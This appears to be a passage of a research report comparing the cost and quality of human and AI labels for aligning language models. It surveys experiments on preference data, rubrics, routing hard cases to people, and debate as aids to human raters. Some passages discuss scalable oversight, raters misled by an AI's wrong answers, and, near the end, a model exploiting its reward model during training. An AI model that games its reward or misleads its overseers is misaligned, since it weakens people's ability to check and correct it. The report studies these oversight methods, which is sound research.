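Banerjee and colleagues checked whether their conclusions held at other prices for human labels, from $1.00 to $1.60. They recalculated the costs of their existing results without training new models, and the pattern didn't change. But actual prices vary far more. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, used 5,000 human labels that cost $416, or about 8 cents each. GPT-5.2 labeled the same kind of comment for a tenth of a cent.

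The table shows what 10,000 human labels would cost at prices from this study and from earlier in the report. The last column compares that cost with $400 of synthetic data, the point by which models had made most of their gains on helpfulness.

| Kind of human label | Price per label | Cost of 10,000 | Multiple of $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a short comment | $0.083 | $830 | 2 |
| Comparing two summaries, 2023 estimate | $0.67 | $6,700 | 17 |
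| Price assumed in the Georgia Tech experiment | $1.30 | $13,000 | 33 |
| Contractor's comparison, early 2025 | $5 to $20 | $50,000 to $200,000 | 125 to 500 |
| Physicist's judgement | $212.50 | $2.1 million | 5,300 |

If it took all 10,000 human-labeled examples to match the performance of $400 of synthetic data, each human label would have to cost 4 cents for the budgets to be equal. Even the simple hate-speech labels cost 8 cents each.

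The lower rows are based on the assumption that an expensive label teaches a model no more than a cheap one, which is surely wrong for difficult subjects. A physicist who spends 45 minutes on two solutions may catch an error that neither a crowdworker nor an LLM judge would notice, so a lab might need far fewer than 10,000 such judgements. We can't tell how many from this experiment, because it didn't include expert labels made under careful oversight.

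Human labels also differ in quality for reasons unrelated to price. Banerjee and colleagues tested the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit scores to infer which of two comments is better. All three models performed worse after training on it than before, even when the researchers restricted the topics and removed pairs with similar scores. A comment may score highly because it's funny or because many people saw it, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

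### Which way the weaknesses point

The $1.30 price favours human labels because it covers only the crowdworkers' pay, not review or a vendor's margin, and it was calculated from a minimum total.

The LLM judge probably favours synthetic data, especially on summaries. The judge that labeled the synthetic summaries had very similar instructions to the one that scored the final models. Both sets of instructions emphasised coverage, accuracy and coherence, and put little weight on tone. Training on the synthetic labels therefore reinforced much of what the test rewarded. The scoring instructions also penalised padding and repetition, and models trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92 tokens on average, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. On helpfulness, synthetic data also led to shorter answers, but LLM judges tend to score long answers higher, so length is unlikely to explain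 its success there.

Banerjee and colleagues checked the scoring judge against two people, both members of the research team, on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%. With so few comparisons, any of these figures could be off by more than ten points. But if two readers often disagree about which summary is better, Llama's 13-point advantage from synthetic data may not matter much to users.

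The age of the human datasets also favours synthetic data. The TL;DR summaries date from 2020 or earlier, and models in the human group first learned to imitate the preferred ones, while the synthetic group imitated answers from a much newer model. The two groups therefore differ in their answers as well as their labels, and the answers may matter more. HelpSteer3, the newest human dataset, was the only one to catch up with the synthetic data.

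Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having people and a model label the same pairs, and they found a tie on two of their three tasks. A stronger test would combine the two designs by having people label a sample of the synthetic pairs and giving each group as many labels as its budget could buy.

The experiment used weak AI models, which biases the comparison towards human labels. The model that wrote the synthetic data had only 8 billion parameters, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger one might reach a higher ceiling. They didn't test synthetic data above $1,000, where more examples of the same kind would probably have added little. But a lab with $13,000 could buy better examples instead. Under the assumptions used earlier, it could get 32 short votes from Claude Fable 5.2 for $1.28, just under the study's price for one human label.

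The experiment didn't measure safety or honesty separately. The judge in its helpfulness test was supposed to consider harmful language, but a single win rate combines that with everything else. A confident false answer can win if the judge misses the mistake. The labeling judge may miss the same kinds of mistake, so training would reinforce them and the test would not detect it. Leaving out a separate honesty measure probably favours AI labels on factual questions, although a hurried crowdworker could miss the errors too. Leaving out a safety measure may put AI labels at a disadvantage, since Lee and colleagues found that they produced the more harmless model.

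### Learning from feedback or copying a stronger model

Some of the improvement that developers credit to AI feedback may come from access to a stronger model, which they could have used more simply by copying its answers. When *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) was published, many open models were first trained to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on comparisons made by GPT-4. The second step clearly helped, but it also introduced a better model, so the improvement might have had little to do with training on preferences.

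To separate the two explanations, they trained several base models on the same prompts in two ways. One group imitated GPT-4's answers to all of the prompts. The other imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the other 90%. GPT-4 then judged both groups on 805 test instructions, which should have favoured the second group because GPT-4 had also supplied that group's training preferences.

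Training only on GPT-4's demonstrations nevertheless matched or beat AI feedback for every base model. Feedback from GPT-4 added little or nothing when GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues found the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. In their results, AI feedback helped most when the model giving it was stronger than the one that wrote the demonstrations.

They explain this with a simplified problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The weak model's answers centre on about the 40th percentile and the strong model's on about the 80th. Comparisons between the weak model's own answers can teach it to prefer its better ones, but it rarely produces anything near the 80th percentile, so there are few excellent answers to reinforce. Imitation trains the weak model directly on the strong model's answers. Feedback could work better than imitation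 if the weak model sometimes wrote better answers than the strong model, because the judge could then reward them.

This matters for the Georgia Tech results because Banerjee and colleagues trained every model to imitate the preferred answers before training it on the preferences. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from copying a newer model's writing. If most of it did, the developer could have skipped the judging, which cost 68 times as much as writing the helpfulness conversations.

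Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. People often write short or mediocre demonstrations, particularly when they have to write many, but they can recognise a detailed answer that they would not have written. A model that only imitates their demonstrations may therefore not learn what they prefer.

Comparisons are also cheaper than demonstrations when people supply them, but not always when language models do. Sharma and colleagues argue that a comparison may cost more than a new answer because the judging model has to read both answers. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports the opposite for school maths problems, with GPT-4o costing $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. The cheaper option depends mainly on how long the answers are and how many votes the developer collects.

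### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and preferences

Most developers use both kinds of data, so they have to decide how much to spend on each. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this in more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They varied the total from 100 to 20,000 examples and the share of demonstrations from zero to 100%, on summaries, helpfulness, instruction following and school maths. They used human data for both stages or neither, so their experiment compares training methods rather than human and AI labels.

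With fewer than about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, it worked better to use more preferences than demonstrations, often about three to one. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

Using no demonstrations hurt performance, most clearly in maths. The base models often answered with a single word or phrase, and preference training alone didn't reliably teach them to write out their steps in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before preference training fixed this and raised scores on analytical tests by 15% to 20%.

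In these experiments, every example initially had the same price. Raghavendra and colleagues then recalculated the results with demonstrations priced from one-fifth to ten times as much as a comparison. At most of these prices, comparisons were still the better purchase after some initial demonstrations. Demonstrations were better only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

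Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, asked how much a lab loses by choosing a slightly wrong split. If P(r) is the model's score when a share r of the budget goes to demonstrations, they call r near-optimal when

P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × the best score at any split

where ε is the loss a developer will accept. With ε at 10%, near-optimal splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. A developer could move from, say, 25% demonstrations to 75% and often stay within it.

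Labs can also use small models to find a good split for larger ones. Wang and colleagues propose testing five splits on the smallest model in a family, then using the middle of that model's near-optimal range for the larger models. In their trials on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the larger model came within 5% of its best score 94.3% of the time. The general pattern also held for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and in some tests at 14 billion parameters.

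They then fixed the budget in dollars and made demonstrations up to ten times as expensive as comparisons. With comparisons at $0.001 each, splitting $10 evenly buys 5,000 comparisons and 5,000 demonstrations at equal prices, but only 500 demonstrations when those cost ten times as much. On maths, the range of near-optimal splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive.

This makes it more plausible that prices influence methods. If many splits work almost equally well, a modest price change can shift a lab's spending from demonstrations to preferences with little loss in quality. But the threshold is relative to the best score, so a model that could reach 80% still counts as near-optimal at 72%, and a lab competing for the top of a benchmark would not consider an eight-point loss small.

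These budgets also leave out the cost of computing. Wang and colleagues estimate that training costs at most $0.0003 per example in their setup, less than even a cheap AI label. At Anthropic, by contrast, research computing appears to cost many times more than human data. Large labs therefore have to consider how much computing each method needs, which could change the best way to split the budget.

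### Rubrics and verifiable rewards

No published experiment appears to compare models trained with human-written rubrics to models trained with model-written rubrics on the same budget. The same appears to be true for human preferences and verifiable rewards. The closest studies compare prices or vary only part of the cost.

Plesner and colleagues tested whether a model needs an expensive judge to learn from a rubric. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, using different LLM judges to apply the rubrics. Three frontier models from different companies then scored the results. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, was the best value overall, with an estimated grading cost 98.8% lower than that of the three frontier models. On average, models trained with it scored one point below those trained with the best judge tested and kept 95% of the available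 improvement.

On the sample of medical questions, grading 1,000 answers cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. At those rates, grading 96,000 answers would cost $43 with Gemma and about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. The difference would pay for about 42 expert rubrics at the earlier estimate of $300 each.

Even cheaper judges were riskier. Choosing the least expensive judge that met a minimum accuracy saved 99.7%, but on the mixed set of medical questions it kept only 46% of the possible improvement. A weak judge left the smallest model worse than before training. Qwen3 8B also finished worse than it started when it served as its own judge, even though its verdicts agreed fairly well with the frontier models'. As in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, accuracy on a fixed set of answers only imperfectly predicted training results.

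This study supports using a cheaper judge, but not a cheaper rubric writer. Plesner and colleagues didn't train any model with the frontier judges because grading with them cost too much, so the saving doesn't come from comparing two equally good models. Three of the four researchers list Handshake AI as their only affiliation, and the fourth has a joint affiliation there. The company sells expert data and benefits if labs spend less on judging and more on experts.

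The available evidence suggests that people write better rubrics and models write cheaper ones. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites an experiment in which human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones with the same judge. Adding synthetic rubrics brought diminishing returns, while adding human rubrics kept improving results, much as in the helpfulness experiment. It is unclear from either finding how many synthetic rubrics a lab could buy for the price of a human one.

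In *RubiCap* (2026), generating reference captions and rubrics for 50,000 images cost about $628, or 1.3 cents per image, while commercial human annotation would have cost $5 to $10 per image. The researchers report that their trained model wrote better captions than human annotators did. However, the human price covers only writing captions, so the study doesn't show what human-written rubrics would have achieved.

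A budget of $30,000 would buy more than two million synthetic rubrics at 1.3 cents each, or 100 expert-written rubrics at $300 each. Few labs have two million distinct medical prompts worth training on. A useful test at equal cost would therefore spend the AI budget on stronger models and on several drafts and checks of each rubric, then ask independent experts to judge the trained models' answers.

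Testing verifiable rewards requires correct answers, which Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Self-Belief Misleads* as often prohibitively expensive to obtain. Developers can instead have the model guess the answers and train on its guesses, but this can make training collapse. A fair comparison with human preferences would have to include the price of correct answers, which are free in experiments on published maths problems.

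## Experiments that spend a small human budget where it matters most

Cheap AI labels can free people to work on hard cases if the developer can tell which cases are hard. In one experiment, models trained with human labels on 6% to 7% of the data did slightly better than models trained on human labels alone. But these methods tend to miss the mistakes an AI judge makes confidently, and AI help can lead human raters to repeat the AI's errors.

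### Why it matters which pairs people see

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs of answers and gets 10% of them wrong. A filter flags 1,500 pairs for human review and catches 70% of the errors, so the flagged pairs contain 700 wrong labels and 800 right ones. People relabel these pairs and are right 90% of the time. They fail to correct 70 of the wrong labels and spoil 80 of the right ones. Adding the 300 errors that the filter missed leaves 450 wrong labels. In general,

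wrong labels left = N × e × (1 − c) + F × (1 − a)

where N is the number of pairs, e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors the filter catches, F is the number of flagged pairs and a is people's accuracy on them.

If the same people relabeled 1,500 random pairs instead, those pairs would contain about 150 errors both before and after the review. The table uses the earlier prices of $8.33 per routine human label and 1.8 cents per AI label.

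| Plan | Human labels | Wrong labels left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 0 | 1,000 | $180 |
| AI labels, people relabel random pairs | 1,500 | 1,000 | $12,675 |
| AI labels, people relabel flagged pairs | 1,500 | 450 | $12,675 |
| Human labels only | 10,000 | 1,000 | $83,300 |

This may be one reason why the simple mixtures that Banerjee and colleagues tested failed. People add nothing where they are no more accurate than the AI. On the flagged pairs, the AI is right only 53% of the time, which is easy to beat. Those pairs are probably harder for people too, but people with even 75% accuracy would reduce the number of wrong labels to 675.

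The lab could also spend up to $55 on each flagged pair without paying more than it would for human labels on everything. That would buy more reviewing time or better-qualified reviewers, but it would not fix the 300 errors outside the flagged set.

### Finding the AI's likely mistakes

A reward model can serve as the filter. In the method of Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, GPT-4o first labels every pair. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and use it to score the same pairs. For each pair they calculate

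Δ = r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)

where the chosen answer is the one GPT-4o preferred. A large positive Δ means that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data. A Δ near or below zero suggests a mistake. The researchers sort the pairs by Δ and reverse the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone, because there the reward model scores the rejected answer much higher. People label pairs from just above that region.

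The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels with high Δ, leaving out many doubtful ones. They repeat each human label several times to give it more weight. After a few rounds, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, so human labels for 6% of the full dataset covered about a quarter of the pairs in that portion.

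On HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, agreement with human labels on test pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the data. On the TL;DR summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labeled 7%. Each targeted label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a randomly placed one on HH-RLHF, and about five times as much on TL;DR.

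They also trained models on the resulting labels with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare these models' answers with those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

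The advantage over human labels is small and depends on an LLM judge. It could be real, because the method removes some noisy labels that the all-human dataset keeps. However, the "human" labels came from existing datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would label a long series of difficult pairs.

Careful selection was not enough on its own. In a five-round test on HH-RLHF, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor removed the doubtful AI ones, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. A few good labels had little effect while many bad ones remained in the data, which is also a problem with simple mixtures.

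In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2025) describe HyPER, a method that predicts how much human labels will improve a reward model. They started with about 10,000 pairs that both people and a language model had labeled. From these they built datasets with different combinations of human and AI labels, trained a reward model on each and recorded its score. They then used the results to train a second model that predicts the score from the kinds of pairs people labeled. For a new dataset, HyPER picks the combination with the highest predicted score, which also determines how many pairs people label.

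The chosen mixtures beat both all-human and all-AI labels by 7% to 13% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels. At $8.33 each, 10,000 human labels would cost $83,300 before the router saved any money, so this approach suits a lab that can reuse the router on many datasets.

### Using a small verified set to guide AI judges

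Human labels can also serve as examples for AI judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs to guide the selection of 26 million, so people checked less than 2% of the final data.

The first stage had eight rounds. In each, the researchers trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones. For each human-verified pair, they then searched a large pool for similar pairs, retrieving more where the reward model did worse. If the model gave the human's choice a probability p of 50% or less, they retrieved eight pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is three pairs when p is 70%. Several language models then labeled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

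In the second stage, the researchers applied the resulting reward model to tens of millions of published pairs. If it gave the existing label a probability above 50%, they could keep the pair without relabeling it, and language models judged the rest. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed.

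Human guidance made a large difference. After eight rounds, the average score on reward-model tests was 83.0 with it and 74.5 with automatic filtering alone. In a separate one-round test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. Liu and colleagues didn't compare their dataset with an all-human one of the same size, which would have been impractical because collecting 26 million labels at their fastest rate of 3,000 a week would take about 167 years.

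The researchers estimate each human-annotated pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. These prices are far below the $8.33 used above. If a five-minute pair cost 70 cents, the annotator earned at most $8.40 an hour. Some of the researchers also labeled pairs without pay, so another lab would probably spend more. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, nine months would yield roughly 78,000 to 117,000 labels, well below the 500,000 ceiling. At the highest price, 117,000 labels would cost about $82,000.

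The value of human labels also depended on the conditions annotators worked in. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 points with a full protocol that included search engines and language models. A lab that used AI labels to save money could therefore get more from its remaining human labels by paying for careful oversight.

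Annotators prioritized pairs with fairly clear answers and discarded those they couldn't decide. This is nearly the opposite of RLTHF, which sends people the doubtful cases. The annotators' approach makes the verified set more consistent, but questions on which reasonable people disagree get the least human attention.

### Which comparisons to buy, and from whom

Even without AI labels, a developer can save human effort by choosing better pairs. If one answer is almost certain to win, asking a person to compare the two teaches the developer very little. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, measured the value of a comparison as

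information gain ≈ p × (1 − p)

where p is the current estimate of the probability that the first answer wins. The value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when p is 90%. Their best method works like a Swiss chess tournament. It pairs items at random in the first round, updates their scores, and then chooses the most informative pairings for each later round.

With 100 items, the tournament took fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to outperform it, so the tournament used about 86% fewer comparisons. But this result comes from a simulation with no human raters. Labs usually compare a few answers to each of many prompts instead of ranking 100 items against one another, so for them the reduction would probably be smaller. Raters would also have to wait for new pairings between rounds.

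Choosing pairs only by how much they improve the average can leave some people's preferences to AI guesses. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied this with simulated users from several regions. A small model guessed each user's preferences, and the researchers could replace 20% of the guesses with the user's recorded choices. They gave each comparison a score of

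s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

where p is the small model's probability that the user prefers answer A, and μ is the average probability from three other models. If the small model gives 90% and the others give 20%, the score is 0.65. If the small model gives 50%, the score is 0.25 whatever the others give. The method can therefore give a likely confident mistake priority over an uncertain guess. Developers can increase the weight of users in a chosen group, or of users whose preferences the current labels represent badly.

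The worst-represented tenth of users in the African collection scored 77.1 with AI guesses alone, on a scale where 100 means perfect labels. Adding human labels for randomly chosen comparisons raised their score to 81.8, as did choosing the comparisons by the small model's uncertainty. The new method raised it to 87.5.

When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of users, that group's score rose by 9 to 10 points and it received more than a third of the human labels, but scores for the worst-represented users fell. The weights mattered much less after training. In the two collections where the researchers varied them, no group's score changed by more than 0.13 points for users in the training data.

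Overall, models trained with 20% human labels recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI guesses and training on the recorded choices. However, the users and their recorded choices were synthetic, and real people may differ from their profiles in ways that all four models miss.

| Experiment | Share of human labels | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 6% | GPT-4o labels | Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% |
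| Xu and colleagues, TL;DR | 7% | GPT-4o labels | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Under 2% of the final data | Automatic filtering after eight rounds | 83.0 instead of 74.5 |
| Ding and colleagues | 20%, simulated | AI labels only and recorded choices only | Recovered 75% to 86% of the gap |

### Mistakes that no person sees

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured how many errors a confidence filter misses. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between valid runs as its confidence. People checked the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower.

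The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. Combining them raised accuracy to 89.3%, because people did better on the 280 uncertain sentences, getting 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%.

These figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes and that 111 of them were among the 280 sentences people checked. The filter therefore sent people 15% of the sentences, which contained 47% of the errors. The AI was confident about the other 125 wrong answers, so no person saw them. Even perfect human raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

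RLTHF has a similar weakness. If GPT-4o consistently preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn to reward length and give the mistaken labels a large positive Δ, so these systematic errors would look like the most reliable labels. Xu and colleagues have a person check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from the high-Δ region. This check could expose a serious misunderstanding of the task but would probably miss a subtle bias.

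A second AI model can catch some confident errors. *ACT as Human* (2025) reports better results when a different model criticises the labels than when the labelling model criticises its own, perhaps because models tend to rate their own outputs more highly. But different models also make many of the same mistakes. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 human judgements on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. The correlation between Claude Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's.

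Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and groups of three people on 62.5%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the correct source would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. No practical method came close on average. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

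The main difficulty was that confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Routing may have succeeded for the DeepMind fact-checker because it worked on a single task and had a confidence measure based on 50 runs.

A lab can look for confident errors by having people check a random sample of the labels its filter passed. In the example at the start of this section, 3.5% of the 8,500 unflagged labels are wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about 18 errors. Raters who are right 90% of the time would also dispute about 48 correct labels, so the lab would need more careful reviewers to tell the real errors from the false alarms.

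### Helping people judge hard cases

Once a lab has chosen the hard cases, it can give raters AI help. In an early experiment described in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), people who saw AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws. But finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to better final judgements. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find errors, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

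Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help for human fact-checkers, and only one, showing search results and quoted evidence, significantly improved accuracy. It raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong. Showing people one argument for each verdict, a very short form of debate, didn't help either.

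In a larger follow-up, majority votes by people given the evidence were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Each judgement took about 4.1 minutes, compared with 2.4 minutes for unassisted work on the full set. The evidence may not have slowed people down, because judgements of similarly difficult sentences in the earlier test averaged 4.2 minutes across all ten groups, including the unassisted one.

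Although evidence slowed the raters down, using it only on the uncertain sentences still saved money. At $20 an hour and six ratings per sentence, rating those 280 sentences with evidence would cost about $2,270 in wages. Rating all 1,918 sentences without assistance would cost about $9,130 and be less accurate. But evidence stopped helping as raters gained experience. By a later round, their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

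Shi and colleagues found a similar danger when raters chose among three answers suggested by Sonnet. On questions Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On questions it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points, so the overall average barely changed. Raters also recognised only 81.2% of unsafe plans by AI agents, down from 89.7%. Taking much longer didn't consistently make people more accurate. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change.

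Another option is to give people something simpler to check. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged an AI's answers, then its critiques of answers. On math questions from Chinese university entrance exams, the AI's answers were right 46.1% of the time. People were right 53.1% of the time when they judged those answers and 56.3% when they judged the critiques. On an English test, people took 22.4 minutes to answer a question and 15.5 minutes to judge critiques. At $20 an hour, judging critiques still costs more than $5 in wages per task, which is expensive for a training label.

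Showing people arguments for both sides might stop them from accepting an AI's answer without question. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer difficult questions while talking to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers first made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

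Longer debates have had better results with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The human experiments had 507 participants, and the researchers aimed for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

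| Help for human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many false beliefs but left individual judges only a little better than chance, which is 50% when choosing between two statements. At 240 words a minute, a judge can read a full debate in about two and a half minutes, which costs 83 cents at $20 an hour. A panel of five would cost about $4.17 in wages, not counting time for discussion.

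Replacing the human judges with cheaper AI models would remove most of that cost, but the results were inconsistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop not statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the group methods Carro and colleagues tested.

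## What labs report about their methods and their reasons

In their technical reports, labs usually give several reasons for a training method, and cost is rarely the first. They more often cite speed, better answers and the shortage of people who can judge difficult work. Labs also replaced people one task at a time, in an order that only partly matches how much money each replacement saved.

### Human labels at OpenAI and Meta

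When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, people supplied every label. Lambert explains in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, that there was no alternative because models couldn't yet write or judge answers well enough.

Cost still affected how carefully OpenAI collected the labels. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons "for cost reasons", although they thought several judgements would help show where people disagreed. A second ranking for each of the 33,000 prompts would have cost $660,000 at $20 per ranking, the top of Lambert's later range for a single comparison. OpenAI also generally told contractors to skip tasks that needed expertise they didn't have, so even in 2022 some answers were too difficult for the contractors to judge.

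OpenAI made this saving on a small part of its spending. The final supervised and reinforcement learning runs for the largest model used less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues say that alignment as a whole, including data, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. A research team may have to work within its own budget, so label prices can constrain it even when they hardly matter to the company.

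Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and about 1.4 million human preference pairs for Llama 2 in 2023. It stopped buying demonstrations after finding that the model's own answers were often as good as those its annotators wrote, and it shifted its annotation effort to preferences. Meta's researchers praised reinforcement learning for its "cost and time effectiveness". Cost therefore influenced Meta's choice, but only between two kinds of human label.

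### The first tasks that labs gave to AI

Anthropic published its constitutional AI paper in December 2022, before GPT-4 made AI feedback practical for most developers. Bai and colleagues wanted to study how AI could help supervise AI, train a harmless model that explained its objections instead of evading questions, make the governing principles more transparent, and avoid having to collect new human labels each time the objective changed. They mentioned efficiency but gave no prices.

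Anthropic used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. Price doesn't explain this division well, because the saving per label would have been similar for both. The saving was also small relative to Anthropic's funding. At $1.30 per label, replacing the 182,831 AI comparisons with human labels would have cost about $240,000, in a year when Anthropic raised $580 million from investors.

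In a 2023 post about its constitution, Anthropic said that human feedback on harmful answers can expose workers to disturbing material, a reason that does distinguish the two tasks. It added that people would struggle to keep up with more complex answers, and that reviewing them takes time and resources many researchers lack.

For Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta kept buying human preferences but relied mainly on model-written demonstrations. Interconnects quotes Thomas Scialom, who led alignment for Llama 3, as saying of RLHF that "It costs less, it's easier" and that it generally performs better. He said he would put his entire alignment data budget into preferences. This is unusually direct about cost for a large lab, but Scialom was comparing preferences with demonstrations, so it doesn't explain a move from human to AI judges.

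Meta's researchers chose DPO for Llama 3.1 partly because it needed less computing than the alternative they tried and did better on instruction-following tests. A team member also said that DPO's simplicity let separate groups work on coding and mathematics at the same time. The price of labels seems to have had little influence on the choice.

Nvidia used far fewer human labels than Meta. For Nemotron-4 340B, also released in 2024, it relied on about 20,000 human-labeled examples, and models generated more than 98% of the alignment data. Nvidia could easily have paid for more labels, but it published the model and its data generation method for other developers to use, and cheap training methods probably help it sell chips. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that people in the field didn't consider Nemotron as strong as Llama 3.1. For several other models, Nvidia has combined human preferences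 from Scale AI with AI feedback.

### Written rules at OpenAI

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had an LLM judge check whether short statements about an answer were true, such as that a refusal contained an apology or sounded judgemental. They needed only about 500 hand-labeled answers to tune the judge's instructions. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback.

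Mu and colleagues complained mainly that human labels were imprecise. Some annotators, for example, had favoured answers that referred users to a US suicide hotline, which would be little use to people elsewhere. The researchers also mentioned the cost of adding or relabelling data when safety policies change. In that case, cost and speed are hard to separate, because the lab has to pay and wait for the new labels.

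OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) replaced all human-written answers with answers that a model wrote while consulting OpenAI's safety rules. A judge model selected the good ones, and the researchers trained a model on them without the rules in the prompt, so that it had to recall the rules. Guan and colleagues argued that as models improve, fewer people are qualified to label their answers. This argument is more convincing for questions about virology or computer security than for ordinary refusals, which a careful person without special training can still judge.

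### Automatic checks at DeepSeek and the Allen Institute

DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, mostly with automatic checks on mathematics, code and similar tasks. Its researchers avoided a reward model for these tasks because the model being trained might learn to exploit it during long training, and because retraining it would take extra computing and complicate the process. In the version of their paper published in *Nature* that September, they added that human examples of reasoning are slow to collect, introduce biases and limit a model to what people can demonstrate.

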